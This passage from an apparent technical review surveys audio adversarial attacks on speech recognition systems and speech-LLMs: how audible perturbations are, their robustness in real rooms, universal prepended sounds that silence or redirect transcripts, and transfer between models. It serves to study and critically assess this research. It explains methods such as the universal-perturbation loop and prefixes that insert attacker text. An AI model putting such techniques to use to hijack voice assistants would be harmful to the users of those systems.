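People often hear the added noise without recognizing the hidden message. *CommanderSong* (2018) hid voice commands in songs, and none of more than 200 online listeners identified a command. But *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* (Yakura and Sakuma, 2018) reports that about 65% of the *CommanderSong* listeners noticed abnormal noise, while only 2.2% thought the lyrics had changed.

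### Quiet in decibels but easy to hear

Most attack papers measure perturbations in decibels instead of running listening tests. In *On the human evaluation of audio adversarial examples*, Vadillo and Santana (2020) checked whether decibel measurements are an adequate substitute. They attacked a small convolutional network that recognises single commands such as "stop" and "left". It has no recurrent layers, but what people hear does not depend on the network's design. For each command, they computed perturbations meant to work on any recording of that word, because they thought perturbations fitted to a single recording were too quiet to be worth testing.

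These perturbations were also very quiet by the usual measure. Their mean relative level was between −40 and −48 dB for every spoken command, compared with −31 dB in Carlini and Wagner's main experiment.

Eighteen listeners first heard 12 clips each, named the command and rated how natural the audio sounded. They named 94% of the commands correctly and made fewer mistakes on the altered clips (4) than on the clean ones (9). However, they gave one of the two best naturalness ratings to 65.5% of the clean clips, compared with 33% of the altered ones.

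The listeners then did an ABX test. In each trial they heard the clean clip and the altered clip, then one of the two again, and had to say which it was. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. They were right 97.2% of the time with quiet recordings, 91.7% with medium ones, and 55.6% with loud ones. Vadillo and Santana conclude that people cannot distinguish the altered clips when the recording is loud, but 20 correct answers in 36 trials are too few to support that. The 95% interval runs from 38% to 72%, so the true rate could be as high as the 66% found in the forced-choice experiment on Lingvo.

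Quiet and loud recordings differed greatly because all the perturbations had the same energy limit, which made them louder relative to the speech when the recording was quiet. An average relative level of −40 dB does not show this variation.

A single distortion figure for the whole clip also hides where the noise falls. Vadillo and Santana separated the spoken part of each recording, defined as the stretch with 95% of the energy, from the background before and after it. In the background, the perturbation's peaks still looked acceptable, but when they compared average levels, the perturbation was above −20 dB in about half the cases.

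The journal version (Vadillo Jueguen and Santana Hermida, 2022) used 36 listeners and reached the same conclusion about the usual metrics. In a statement from the University of the Basque Country, Vadillo said that the problem was open and that different types of audio would probably need different metrics.

Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi (2023) compared SNR with human judgement more directly in *An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples*. They attacked a transcriber with convolutional and recurrent layers, with and without a masking penalty, and had 25 colleagues and friends judge the results. The average SNR was 22.7 dB for the unmasked examples and 7.1 dB for the masked ones, which means the masked perturbations had about 37 times as much energy relative to the speech. Yet participants rated 36% of the masked clips as clean, compared with 14% of the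 unmasked ones, and ranked the masked version best for quality, the opposite of the order SNR would give.

Masking worked less well here than in the tests on Lingvo. Participants judged 44% of the masked clips identical to the original, compared with 76% in the Lingvo tests, and they picked out the original in 80% of the pairs. One possible reason is that Ettenhofer and colleagues allowed a louder perturbation because they counted on the stronger masking by noise-like sounds, which Qin and colleagues had left out. The survey's audio player also displayed a small picture of each waveform, so some participants may have seen a difference that they couldn't hear.

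Computed quality scores are a partial substitute for listening tests. In *Perceptual Based Adversarial Audio Attacks*, which attacks DeepSpeech, adding a masking penalty lowered the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB but raised the PESQ quality score from 3.3 to 4.0, on a scale that ends at 4.5. The direction of this change agrees with the listening tests. However, the paper calls its attacks "virtually imperceptible to listeners" without testing any listeners. PESQ was developed to assess telephone networks and speech codecs, and a high score does not mean that nobody can hear the difference.

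Experts can't always hear the change either. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) ran an ABX test with 15 audio and multimedia researchers who used high-quality equipment. The attacks targeted noise-removal models rather than transcription models. Average accuracy over 12 pairs was not significantly above chance, but it varied widely between participants. The paper calls this evidence preliminary and notes that a less conservative statistical test might have found a significant effect.

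### The cost of surviving a room

All of these clips reach the network as files. When a loudspeaker plays a clip, the microphone also picks up echoes from the walls, floor and furniture. An impulse response r gives the delay and strength of each echo, and the microphone receives the convolution (x + δ) ∗ r, a sum of delayed and weakened copies of the clip. A perturbation fitted to exact sample values rarely still works after the echoes are added.

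Qin and colleagues tested 100 clips in 100 simulated rooms. Neither their masked examples nor those made with Carlini and Wagner's method produced the target sentence. They then computed new perturbations, with and without masking, that had to work across many other simulated rooms. For the error rates below, transcripts of the original speech are compared with the speaker's words, and transcripts of the altered clips with the attacker's sentence.

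| Audio | Sentences fully correct in simulated rooms | WER in simulated rooms | Listeners who reported noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original speech | 31% | 15.4% | 6% |
| Robust examples | 63% | 14.5% | 100% |
| Robust and masked examples | 50% | 23.0% | 83% |

The rooms also made ordinary speech harder to transcribe. The share of original sentences that Lingvo got entirely right fell from 59% to 31%, though that comparison also involves a smaller set of clips. As in the tests on files, Lingvo got more of the attacker's sentences entirely right than the original ones.

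Masking still helped, as participants preferred the robust masked examples to the unmasked ones 91% of the time. But they also picked out the clean original in 89% of the pairs with a robust masked example, compared with 66% for the masked examples that worked only as files. The robust examples kept almost none of the benefit that masking had shown in the single-clip test.

The 50% success rate may also slightly overstate how well the attack works. It seems to cover only the 81% of robust examples that could be made much less audible without losing their robustness. If the other 19% count as failures, the rate is about 40%.

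Reports of noise in clean speech fell from 19% in the first study to 6% in this one. Qin and colleagues attribute this to contrast, because clean clips seem cleaner just after obviously noisy ones. The same effect may have made the masked examples seem cleaner in the first study, where the Carlini and Wagner clips were much noisier. The two studies' percentages are therefore not strictly comparable, but a contrast effect can hardly explain a rise from 23% to 83%.

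In theory, echoes should not make a masked perturbation audible. A room strengthens or weakens each frequency by the same factor in the speech and in the perturbation, so a perturbation below the masking threshold should stay roughly below it, provided that most of the echo's energy arrives within one 128-millisecond analysis window. But to produce the same text in many rooms, the perturbation evidently has to be too large for the speech to mask, even before the room adds echoes.

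### Real loudspeakers

Yakura and Sakuma attacked DeepSpeech through a loudspeaker and over FM radio. They altered short clips of a Bach cello suite and a pop song so that DeepSpeech would output "hello world", "open the door" or "ok google". Each of the six combinations of clip and phrase worked in all ten playbacks, at signal-to-noise ratios (SNRs) between 0.2 and 13.4 dB. At 0.2 dB, the perturbation has about 95% as much energy as the music. The perturbation could be quieter if the attack only had to work about half the time. For "hello world" in the Bach clip, this raised the SNR from 9.3 to 11.9 dB, a 45% reduction in the perturbation's energy.

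Twenty-five online participants listened to each clip. Depending on the clip, between 32% and 56% heard something abnormal, which they compared to birds in the background or a bad phone connection. Nobody heard the target phrase. Even when given eight phrases to choose from, at most two of the 25 picked the right one for any clip. Yakura and Sakuma concluded that their examples are "almost unnoticeable to humans".

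Qin and colleagues object that these perturbations are often much larger than theirs, and in one case larger than the original audio. That case is probably a clip in an earlier version of the paper, in which "open the door" required an SNR of −2.7 dB. That perturbation had almost twice the energy of the music, and 64% of listeners heard something abnormal.

The listening test provides good evidence that people don't hear the hidden phrase, but the objection that they can hear the noise seems right. A third to a half of listeners noticed it, although there is no figure for how many would have found the unaltered music abnormal. Yakura and Sakuma's attack worked in a real room with phrases of two or three words. Qin and colleagues hid whole sentences, but acknowledge that their robust examples do not fully work over the air.

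*Metamorph* (Chen, Shangguan and colleagues, 2020) extended the range of attacks on DeepSpeech. One version of the attack succeeded 90% of the time at 6 metres with a clear line of sight, and had a computed distortion score of 25.2 (lower is better). A version designed for better sound quality scored 21.1 but reached the same success rate at only 3 metres. Chen and colleagues give Yakura and Sakuma's attack a score of 25.1 and a success rate of 80% at half a metre. They call their own audio imperceptible, but the distortion scores only rank the attacks and don't establish that any of them is inaudible.

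Success in simulated rooms may not predict success in real ones. Ettenhofer and colleagues compared four versions of their attack on 50 LibriSpeech clips, with target sentences of four to nine words. The error rates again use the attacker's sentence as the reference.

| Version | Average SNR | WER in simulated rooms | Clips rated clean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither robust nor masked | 22.7 dB | 100% | 14% |
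| Masked | 7.1 dB | 100% | 36% |
| Robust | 15.6 dB | 36.5% | 2% |
| Robust and masked | 3.6 dB | 26.4% | 6% |

Participants rated 82% of the unaltered clips as clean. In a small office, with the loudspeaker 50 centimetres from the microphone, the error rate of the robust version rose from 36.5% to 94.8%, and that of the robust masked version from 26.4% to 97.4%. (One table in the paper prints these rates under the wrong headings.) Neither version produced an exact target sentence. At 3 metres the robust version's error rate was 99%. When the simulated rooms echoed about as much as the office, the error rate for one short target, "please open the door", fell to 74.8%, and 8.4% of the playbacks produced it exactly. Ettenhofer and colleagues suspect that the simulation left out relevant distortions, such as those of the loudspeaker and microphone. The success rates of 63% and 50% on Lingvo,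 which also come from simulated rooms, may also be too high.

Results differ on whether masking makes an attack less durable. On Lingvo, masking reduced success from 63% to 50%. In the simulated rooms of Ettenhofer and colleagues, it improved the error rate from 36.5% to 26.4%. *Over-the-air White-box Attack on the Wav2Vec Speech Recognition Neural Network* reports that adding a masking penalty raised the number of exact transcripts from zero to four when one altered recording was played ten times through a portable speaker.

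Extra energy could explain the first of these improvements. The robust masked perturbations had about 16 times the energy of the robust unmasked ones, because the masking penalty limits only the part above the threshold. Longer optimisation may also have contributed, since the masked version took 11.5 hours in the Wav2Vec experiment and the unmasked one took one hour. Ten playbacks is also a small sample.

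Making the perturbation more durable also made it easier to hear in both listening studies that measured this effect. Ettenhofer and colleagues' participants rated 36% of masked clips as clean, but only 6% when the attack also had to work when played in a room. The Wav2Vec attack was not formally tested on listeners, but the paper reports that the perturbation was still audible as noise. Wav2Vec is a transformer, so the difficulty of keeping an attack both hidden and effective in a room is not limited to recurrent networks.

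## One perturbation for every utterance

The attacks described so far compute a new perturbation for each recording. This can take minutes or hours and requires the whole recording, so an attacker can't do it to live speech. With a universal perturbation, the attacker computes one sound in advance and combines it with whatever people say later.

The objective is a loss summed over many recordings. For a targeted attack, Lu and colleagues write it as

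minimise Σ_{x in D} loss(T(δ, x), t), subject to max|δ| < ε,

where D is a training set of recordings, t is the attacker's text, ε caps the size of each sample, and T is the operation that combines the perturbation with the speech.

A perturbation computed from a single recording rarely works on other speech. Lu and colleagues computed five such perturbations, meant to make an attention model (LAS) output an empty transcript. On average, these worked on 0.7% of the recordings in LibriSpeech's clean test set. A perturbation computed from the full training set of 281,241 recordings worked on 99.4%.

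A simplified calculation suggests why. Suppose the gradient for each recording has a part of length 1 that all recordings share and a part of length 10 whose direction is unrelated from one recording to the next. A step based on one recording then mostly fits that recording. Over 1,000 recordings, the shared parts add up to a length of 1,000, while the unrelated parts largely cancel and their sum has a length of only about 10√1,000 ≈ 316.

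### A universal perturbation for DeepSpeech

Neekhara, Hussain and colleagues (2019), in *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for Speech Recognition Systems*, attacked Mozilla's DeepSpeech with a perturbation of 150,000 samples, or about nine seconds. They cut it short for shorter recordings and padded it with silence for longer ones. Their program built the perturbation v from 5,000 Common Voice recordings, one at a time:

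- If v already ruins the transcript of recording x_i, the program moves on to the next recording.
- Otherwise, it searches for a small addition r that ruins the transcript, by minimising c‖r‖² − CTC(x_i + v + r, C(x_i)). The minus sign means that the search raises the CTC loss on the original transcript C(x_i).
- It adds r to v and clips any sample that exceeds the cap.

The program goes through the recordings until v works on a large enough share of a separate validation set. An addition to v for one recording can undo its effect on an earlier one, so a single pass may not be enough.

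Neekhara and colleagues count a transcript as ruined if its character error rate is above 0.5, which means that the edits amount to more than half the length of the original transcript. They measure errors against DeepSpeech's own transcript of the clean recording, so the network's ordinary mistakes don't count as successful attacks.

| Cap on each sample | Mean relative level | Success on DeepSpeech | Mean character error rate | Success on WaveNet |
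|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −41.9 dB | 56% | 0.64 | not reported |
| 150 | −38.3 dB | 72% | 0.82 | 27% |
| 200 | −35.8 dB | 80% | 0.95 | 31% |
| 300 | −32.3 dB | 89% | 1.11 | 42% |
| 400 | −29.8 dB | 88% | 1.07 | 63% |

At a cap of 300, the perturbation is about as loud as Carlini and Wagner's perturbations, which average −31 dB, but it only causes large errors rather than producing a chosen sentence. It also fails on 11% of recordings.

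Random noise with the same cap succeeded far less often. The comparison slightly favours the universal perturbation, which can be up to 4.8 dB louder. Uniform noise between −100 and 100 has a root-mean-square value of 58, while a perturbation that stays near its cap can approach 100.

The last column of the table shows how well the perturbation transfers to another network. Neekhara and colleagues computed it on DeepSpeech, then tested it on a transcriber based on WaveNet, a convolutional network without recurrent layers. The success rate on WaveNet kept rising with loudness after it had levelled off on DeepSpeech, so part of the effect may be ordinary noise. They report no random-noise test on WaveNet that could settle this. Still, a perturbation that causes errors in both networks probably doesn't depend entirely on DeepSpeech's LSTM.

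Neekhara and colleagues call their perturbations "quasi-imperceptible" but did not test them on listeners. A universal perturbation is harder to hide than one made for a single recording, because the masking threshold depends on where the vowels and pauses fall, which the attacker doesn't know in advance. The perturbation therefore continues at full strength through every pause.

### Three decoders under the same attack

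Lu and colleagues at Google tried the harder task of making a model output a chosen text for any recording. They attacked an attention model, a transducer and a CTC model with four seconds of sound. They either mixed the sound into the start of the speech or played it before the unaltered speech. They counted an attack as successful only if the whole transcript matched the target.

The table gives success rates on LibriSpeech's clean test set, with the mean relative level in brackets.

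| Target | Model | Added sound | Prepended sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| "thank you" | LAS | 98.7% (−0.6 dB) | 99.9% (−23.5 dB) |
| "thank you" | Transducer | 1.9% (+6.0 dB) | 35.7% (−0.2 dB) |
| "thank you" | CTC | 0% (+6.0 dB) | 0% (−0.3 dB) |
| Empty transcript | LAS | 99.4% (−7.7 dB) | 99.5% (−30.9 dB) |
| Empty transcript | Transducer | 14.7% (+6.0 dB) | 41.2% (−3.5 dB) |
| Empty transcript | CTC | 3.3% (+6.0 dB) | 1.3% (−4.7 dB) |

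These perturbations were not meant to be imperceptible. The cap on their amplitude was 32,768, the full range of 16-bit audio, and the perturbations for the transducer and CTC models used all of it. At +6 dB, their peaks are twice as high as those of the speech.

Quieter sounds worked much less well on the transducer. With a prepended sound and what appears to be the empty target, success fell from 41.2% to 28.6% when the cap was lowered to 4,000, and to 3.3% at 2,000. Even 2,000 is almost seven times the cap at which Neekhara and colleagues ruined 89% of DeepSpeech's transcripts.

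The attack worked on LAS mainly when the target phrase was short and common. With the perturbation prepended to the speech, "carpe diem" succeeded 95.7% of the time and "to be or not to be" 66.9%. Extending the second phrase with "that is the question" lowered its rate to 1.6%, and a long sentence about Sisyphus never worked. Lu and colleagues noticed that the perturbations contained sounds resembling the target phrase, so the attack may work partly by playing the model a distorted version of the phrase.

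### Why the attention model stops early

In an example that Lu and colleagues plotted, the attention weights stay on the perturbed opening. The decoder outputs the target and then the end symbol, without using the rest of the recording. This would explain why four seconds of sound can override an utterance of any length.

The LSTM in the decoder is a less likely explanation. The transducer has an LSTM of the same design, but the added "thank you" worked on only 1.9% of its transcripts. Unlike an attention decoder, a transducer can't stop before the last frame.

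Whisper has the same weakness, although it is not recurrent. In *Muting Whisper*, Raina, Ma and colleagues (2024) computed a separate 0.64-second sound for each of eight Whisper models. They prepended it to recordings to make the model output its end symbol first, which leaves the transcript empty. Each sound did this for more than 97% of the test recordings, while a random segment had no such effect.

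Raina and colleagues also used gradients to measure how strongly the first output depended on each part of the audio. When the attack silenced the medium-sized model, the gradient was about 24 times as large for the prepended sound as for the speech. When the attack failed, the gradient was larger for the speech. The failures were mostly long recordings, averaging 43 words compared with 17 for the successes. Their transcripts still became shorter, mainly because words were missing.

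### The transducer's decoder state

Prepended sound was far more effective on the transducer than added sound. The length of the recording explains part of the difference. With an added sound and the empty target, success fell sharply when the speech outlasted the four-second perturbation, because the model could still transcribe the clean remainder. With a prepended sound, success barely changed with length, even though the speech itself was entirely clean.

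Something must therefore carry the sound's effect forward after the sound ends. Lu and colleagues hypothesise that the prepended sound drives the decoder into "bad RNN states", so that it can no longer align text with audio. They did not inspect those states or repeat the attack on a transducer without an LSTM.

The structure of a transducer makes this hypothesis doubtful. Its LSTM is in the prediction network, which reads only text, and emitting a blank leaves that network's state unchanged, as *Recognizing long-form speech using streaming end-to-end models* (2019) explains. If the final transcript is empty, the LSTM stayed in its initial state throughout, yet the empty target had the higher success rate of the two.

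With "thank you" as the target, the LSTM changes state, but only to the state that those words would produce in any recording. This could still help the attacker if the phrase often ends an utterance in the training data, since the model would be more likely to output blanks afterwards. But the sound can't put the LSTM into an abnormal state without first making the model output abnormal text.

The encoder, a Conformer in all three models, is more likely to carry the effect forward, because its attention layers can pass information from the prepended sound to later frames. *RNN-T Models Fail to Generalize to Out-of-Domain Audio* (Chiu, Narayanan and colleagues, 2020) reports a similar failure without an attacker. Transducers trained on short clips left out long stretches of longer recordings. In one case, the beam search kept the empty transcript as a candidate until it and its continuations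 had displaced the correct text.

To find the cause, Chiu and colleagues trained a whole transducer for 50,000 steps and then continued training only some of its parts. They tested it on long passages of synthetic speech:

| Parts trained after the first 50,000 steps | Word error rate |
|---|---|
| All | 45.1% |
| Encoder only | 48.7% |
| Prediction network only | 14.0% |

The encoder evidently caused most of the damage, but it consisted of LSTM layers, so this experiment doesn't show how a Conformer would behave. It does suggest that a recurrent encoder can cause the kind of failure that Lu and colleagues attributed to a recurrent decoder.

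### What CTC resists

Lu and colleagues think the CTC model is resistant because it predicts each frame's label independently of the other labels, so a false "thank you" at the start can't influence later words through the text.

This removes only one of the two ways the prepended sound can affect later output. The sound can still affect later frames through the encoder, but in this experiment that was not enough to suppress the speech, even when the sound was very loud. Training with different losses may also have made some of the encoders more sensitive than others to unusual openings. Four seconds of prepended silence raised the word error rate from 4.9% to 11.9% for LAS and from 2.6% to 4.5% for the transducer, but left the CTC model at 3.6%.

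The added-sound test was also harder for CTC and the transducer than for LAS. Recordings in LibriSpeech's harder test set average 6.2 seconds, so a four-second perturbation often leaves clean speech at the end. To output only "thank you", a CTC model would have to produce blanks or spaces throughout that clean speech. Lu and colleagues did not try a perturbation that covered the whole recording.

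When they used Neekhara and colleagues' untargeted objective instead, the order of the models reversed. On the clean test set, the word error rate was 76.0% for LAS, 87.5% for the transducer and 106.1% for CTC. The CTC model resisted targeted attacks, which try to replace the transcript with a chosen phrase, but it made the most errors under the untargeted one. This fits the high success rates on DeepSpeech, which also uses CTC.

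A transcript with a high error rate can still contain some of the original text. In an example from LAS, the speaker said "i really liked that account of himself better than anything else he said". The altered transcript begins with nonsense about Martha and someone's wife, but it keeps "himself" and "better" and ends with "anything else he said". Aligning the two sentences takes 16 edits for 13 original words, a word error rate of 123%, although six of the original words remain in order.

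Here the main point, that the speaker liked the account, is lost. But inserting 16 words, with no other errors, would give the same 123% and leave the whole sentence readable. Neekhara and colleagues' character threshold has the same weakness. If "turn off the light" becomes "and so turn off the light now", the 11 added characters are 61% of the original length, and the attack counts as a success.

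### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later experiments confirm that a short sound prepended to a recording can control models that determine when their output ends. In *Universal Acoustic Adversarial Attacks for Flexible Control of Speech-LLMs*, Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025) attacked two systems that connect an audio encoder to a large language model. On Qwen2-Audio, a 0.64-second sound did not suppress the output for any recording, but a 3.2-second sound suppressed it for nearly all of them. On Granite-Speech, the longer sound suppressed the output for 98.5% of recordings under greedy decoding but only 46% under beam search, which was set to favour longer outputs.

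*GhostPrefix* (Liu, Innuganti and Yan, 2026) qualifies the CTC result. It prepended one second of sound to recordings, which made five CTC models begin their transcripts with "Give me a wrong answer" on 94% to nearly 100% of them. The models still transcribed the speech that followed, with a word error rate of 1% to 4% compared with their normal output.

This is compatible with Lu and colleagues' 0%, because their target required the speaker's words to disappear. An attacker can evidently make a CTC model write a phrase where the sound plays, and that may be enough to do harm. In one test, the same inserted sentence led a Whisper-based voice assistant to name Albuquerque as the capital of the United States.

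Liu and colleagues also replaced whole transcripts, with success rates of 84% to nearly 100% on eight models that write text token by token. They report no such test for CTC, so whether current CTC models would resist such an attack remains open. But they argue, like Lu and colleagues, that with CTC a short sound affects only its own part of the transcript.

Making universal perturbations hard to notice is still difficult. Liu and colleagues made some of their sounds resemble a phone notification or a car horn, since a prepended sound only has to pass for an ordinary noise. Twenty listeners rated them between 2.4 and 2.9 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 4.1 for real environmental sounds.

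Perturbations added to the speech itself are harder to make imperceptible. Sun, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *DUAP*, computed one on Whisper that caused character error rates of at least 0.5 on all 150 test recordings, both on Whisper and on the recurrent Deep Speech 2. But the perturbation had five times as much energy as the speech (an SNR of −7 dB). Without a test of equally loud random noise, we can learn little from this result about any specific weakness of Deep Speech 2. A masking penalty raised the computed quality score only from 1.625 to 1.632 on a scale from 1 to 5.

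*Whispering Under the Eaves* (2025) also concludes that universal attacks still need perturbations large enough to degrade the audio. In *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, imperceptible universal perturbations only slightly impaired noise-removal models.

An attacker can also tailor a perturbation to each utterance without waiting for the whole recording. The attack in *Hearing the Unspoken* (Xie, Cullen and colleagues, 2026) takes the first few seconds of an utterance, uses a language model to predict the next words, and generates a perturbation for the speech still to come. At an SNR of 20 dB, the attack raised the word error rate of the transformer-based Wav2Vec 2.0 from 2% to 36%.

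Neither Ma and colleagues nor Liu and colleagues attacked a transducer, so their results don't show whether a current one, such as Parakeet with its LSTM prediction network, is as vulnerable to prepended sound as the model that Lu and colleagues tested in 2021.

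## Whether a perturbation made for one model fools another

Commercial transcription services usually keep their parameters private, which rules out a white-box attack. Attacks that query the service are still possible, but the four listed in *Zero-Query Adversarial Attack on Black-box Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) need between about 1,500 and 300,000 queries per altered recording. Services often charge for queries, and a long run of nearly identical recordings is easy to detect.

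An attacker can avoid querying the target by computing the perturbation on another model, called the surrogate, but this works only if the perturbation transfers to the target. If it doesn't, a white-box attack on DeepSpeech threatens only people who run that exact copy.

How often perturbations transfer depends heavily on the attacker's goal. An untargeted perturbation transfers if it causes the second model to make any errors. For example, Neekhara and colleagues' universal perturbation for DeepSpeech also disrupted a convolutional network. A targeted perturbation transfers only if the second model outputs the attacker's text, which is much harder to achieve.

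### Identically trained copies of DeepSpeech

In an appendix to their survey *SoK*, Abdullah and colleagues tested targeted transfer under conditions that favoured the attacker. They trained nine copies of DeepSpeech that differed only in the random seed, which determines the starting weights. They then used Carlini and Wagner's method to perturb 98 recordings that every copy transcribed correctly, making one copy output phrases such as "open the door".

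This produced 17,243 altered recordings for 11 phrases. None of them made another copy output the target phrase, or even include it among its ten most probable transcripts. Using the same seed made no difference. Abdullah and colleagues attribute this to the graphics cards, whose calculations vary slightly from run to run, so even training runs with the same setup produce different networks.

Another test used projected gradient descent, which can keep strengthening an example after it first succeeds. None of the 239,968 examples transferred, although the surrogate was more than 90% confident in each. These totals overstate the number of independent trials. In the first test, 98 recordings and 11 phrases make only 1,078 pairs, and many of the files are snapshots of the same attack. Still, having no successes in roughly a thousand attempts implies a true transfer rate well below 1%.

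Transfer did occur when the target text was very close to the original. Abdullah and colleagues used the surrogate's second most likely transcription as the target, for example "Mary belittled a lamb" for "Mary had a little lamb". Of these examples, 6.5% transferred with slight distortion and 40% with heavy distortion. When the target was the third most likely transcription, the rates fell to 3% and 31%. So the copies of DeepSpeech share some weaknesses, but too few for a quiet perturbation to make them all output an unrelated sentence.

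### Changing one part at a time

In *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems* (2022), Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues ran an ablation, removing or replacing one component of a transcriber at a time, to find out which ones prevent transfer.

Their baseline was a very small transcriber for the spoken digits one to nine. It computed MFCCs, passed them through a network with a plain recurrent layer, and output a character for each frame. They trained five copies with the same settings and seed, and attacked each copy for 500 steps, saving the audio every 50 steps. They kept only the 4,050 examples in which the attacked copy was more than 99% confident, and played these to the other four copies. On average, 42% transferred.

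They then changed one component, trained five new copies and repeated the attack. In the table, agreement measures how consistently the five copies label unaltered recordings.

| Change to the baseline | Accuracy | Agreement | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 92% | 42% |
| Convolution instead of the recurrent layer | 94% | 91% | 88% |
| Trainable layers instead of MFCCs | 95% | 94% | 60% |
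| One label per recording instead of one character per frame | not reported | not reported | 99% |
| 30 words instead of 9 | 92% | 87% | 19% |
| Sequences of four digits | 95% | 86% | 4% |
| Images of digits instead of audio | 93% | 92% | 19% |

The form of the output had the largest effect on transfer. To transfer "cat" to a model that labels every frame, the second model must also output "c", "a" and "t". If it outputs "h" in the first few frames, the result is "hat" and the attack fails. If the model gives the whole recording one label, only that label has to match. An ordinary image classifier also outputs one label, and when Abdullah and colleagues attacked small ones trained on handwritten digits, every example transferred.

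Longer sequences transfer less often because each added word is another chance of failure. If each digit transferred independently 42% of the time, all four would transfer about 3% of the time (0.42⁴), close to the measured 4%. The number of words is therefore enough to explain the result for four-digit sequences. At the same rate per word, a 15-word sentence would transfer about twice in a million attempts.

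The MFCC result may be related to overfitting, in which a perturbation exploits peculiarities of one model that others lack. Without MFCCs, the transfer rate fell from 65% after 50 attack steps to 57% after 500, but with them it stayed constant. Abdullah and colleagues suggest that the fixed filters smooth the network's input, which makes each copy more robust to examples from the others.

### What the ablation shows about recurrence

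Replacing the recurrent layer with a convolution more than doubled the transfer rate, at almost the same accuracy. This is direct evidence that recurrence can hinder transfer, but it doesn't show that recurrent models are harder to attack. All 4,050 examples had fooled their own surrogates with over 99% confidence, and all five recurrent copies were vulnerable, though to different perturbations. An attacker who has the target model's parameters doesn't need another copy, so low transfer hinders only attackers without them, and publishing the model would remove that obstacle.

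The swap also limited context, because a convolution uses only a fixed stretch of audio around each frame. Copies that depend on less context may have fewer ways to differ. An attention layer, which uses the whole recording but has no recurrent state, could have separated the effect of recurrence from that of context, but Abdullah and colleagues didn't include one.

They also did not cap the size of the perturbation, although the attack penalised it. The 42% and 88% are therefore not rates for changes that people can't hear.

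The biggest uncertainty is whether the result applies to full-size systems. The small models had about 250,000 parameters, less than 1% of the number in Mozilla's first DeepSpeech release. Abdullah and colleagues had started with DeepSpeech, but transfer stayed at 0% whichever component they removed or changed. They then trained several large models on LibriSpeech with wav2letter, a convolutional design without a recurrent layer, and again nothing transferred.

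Targeted perturbations failed to transfer in the wav2letter experiment even without recurrence, so recurrence can't be the only explanation. If single words transferred 88% of the time, as in the small convolutional models, a 15-word sentence would still transfer about 15% of the time, but the measured rate was zero. A large vocabulary, a large network or both must therefore be enough to block targeted transfer. Recurrence might reduce transfer in large models too, but an experiment can't detect this when the rate is already zero. Abdullah and colleagues expect LSTMs to reduce transfer more than their plain recurrent layer did, because LSTMs have more weights, but they didn't train any small models with LSTMs to test this.

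### Perturbations that sound more like the target

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2021), a different group from the one behind *Metamorph*, offer a rival explanation in *A Modularized Approach to Study the Security of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*. They argue that the examples in the DeepSpeech test were overfitted to their surrogate model, and that transfer depends less on how similar two models are than on how robustly the audio contains the features of the target phrase.

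CTC makes it easy for a perturbation to overfit to one model. It requires only that a word's letters appear in the right order, so an attacker can make DeepSpeech output "weather" from a stretch of audio far shorter than anyone would need to say it. Nothing in that audio needs to resemble the spoken word, so there is no reason to expect a second model to transcribe that word.

To test their explanation, Chen and colleagues used the same gradient-based attack but added random noise during the optimisation and restricted the perturbation to frequencies between 200 and 4,000 Hz. They computed perturbations on DeepSpeech 0.1.0 for two-second clips of songs. Five of their ten target phrases then transferred to other systems:

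| Target phrase | DeepSpeech 0.2.0 | Microsoft's speech service |
|---|---|---|
| where is my car | 140 of 141 | 120 of 141 |
| how is the weather | 13 of 78 | 75 of 78 |
| open the front door | 10 of 59 | 13 of 59 |
| open the website | 0 of 69 | 30 of 69 |
| turn off the light | 0 of 92 | 87 of 92 |

Four of the five phrases transferred more often to Microsoft's service than to the next version of DeepSpeech, which is hard to explain if transfer depends on how similar the models are. But the evidence is weaker than the fractions suggest. Each row consists of snapshots from one attack on one song clip, so the table covers only five attacks. Chen and colleagues also counted a transfer as successful if the phrase appeared anywhere in DeepSpeech's ten most probable transcripts or Microsoft's top five.

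The perturbations were also loud. Their SNRs ranged from about 4 to 12 dB, so they had between 6% and 41% of the music's energy. Chen and colleagues have shown that targeted transfer from a recurrent transcriber is possible, contrary to the survey's broader conclusion, but they haven't shown it with perturbations that people wouldn't notice.

Later work from an overlapping group found the same trade-off. Guo, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Towards the Transferable Audio Adversarial Attack via Ensemble Methods*, attacked a Kaldi model and tried the results on three Chinese speech services. Without added noise, one or two of 20 examples worked on each service. With the most effective noise level, 11 or 12 did, but the noise completely covered the original audio. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the surrogate at each step, worked about as well, on 11 to 13 examples. They queried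 the services throughout the optimisation and counted an example if any version of it worked, so an attacker who gets only one attempt would succeed less often.

Fang and colleagues took the idea of robust features furthest. They start with a quiet, synthesised copy of the spoken command and refine it on several convolutional and transformer surrogates. The resulting perturbation succeeded every time on 16 open-source systems and four online services, without any queries. The average SNRs were 19.7 and 21.9 dB, so the perturbation had about 1% of the energy of the original audio. It was far quieter than in the song experiment, but still near the level at which Olivier and Raj expect noise to start disturbing comprehension.

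Closely masked perturbations seem to transfer worst. In the noise-removal experiments of *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?*, hidden attacks didn't transfer between designs, or even between three versions of the same model. A perturbation computed on two of the versions together only slightly worsened the speech from the third. Noise removal is a different task from transcription, but in either, staying below a masking threshold leaves the optimiser little room for features that would affect other models.

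### Self-supervised models

The strongest evidence of quiet targeted transfer comes from a different kind of model, one trained by self-supervised learning. Such a model first trains on unlabelled audio, typically by predicting hidden parts of it, and only then learns to transcribe. Olivier, Abdullah and Raj (2022), in *Watch What You Pretrain For*, computed perturbations for 85 LibriSpeech recordings on two such transformers, Wav2Vec 2.0 and HuBERT. They optimised each perturbation against both models at once for 10,000 steps, with dropout switched on, and used a third model to decide which version to keep. The average SNR was 30 dB.

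They then tested the recordings on 12 other models. Targeted success here is 100% minus the word error rate against the attacker's sentence, so a transcript that matches only part of that sentence counts as a partial success. Untargeted success is the word error rate against the speaker's words, capped at 100%.

| Target models | Targeted success | Untargeted success |
|---|---|---|
| Six that pretrained on the same kind of audiobook data as the surrogates | 50–81% | 100% |
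| Two that pretrained on other or more varied data | 20–22% | 100% |
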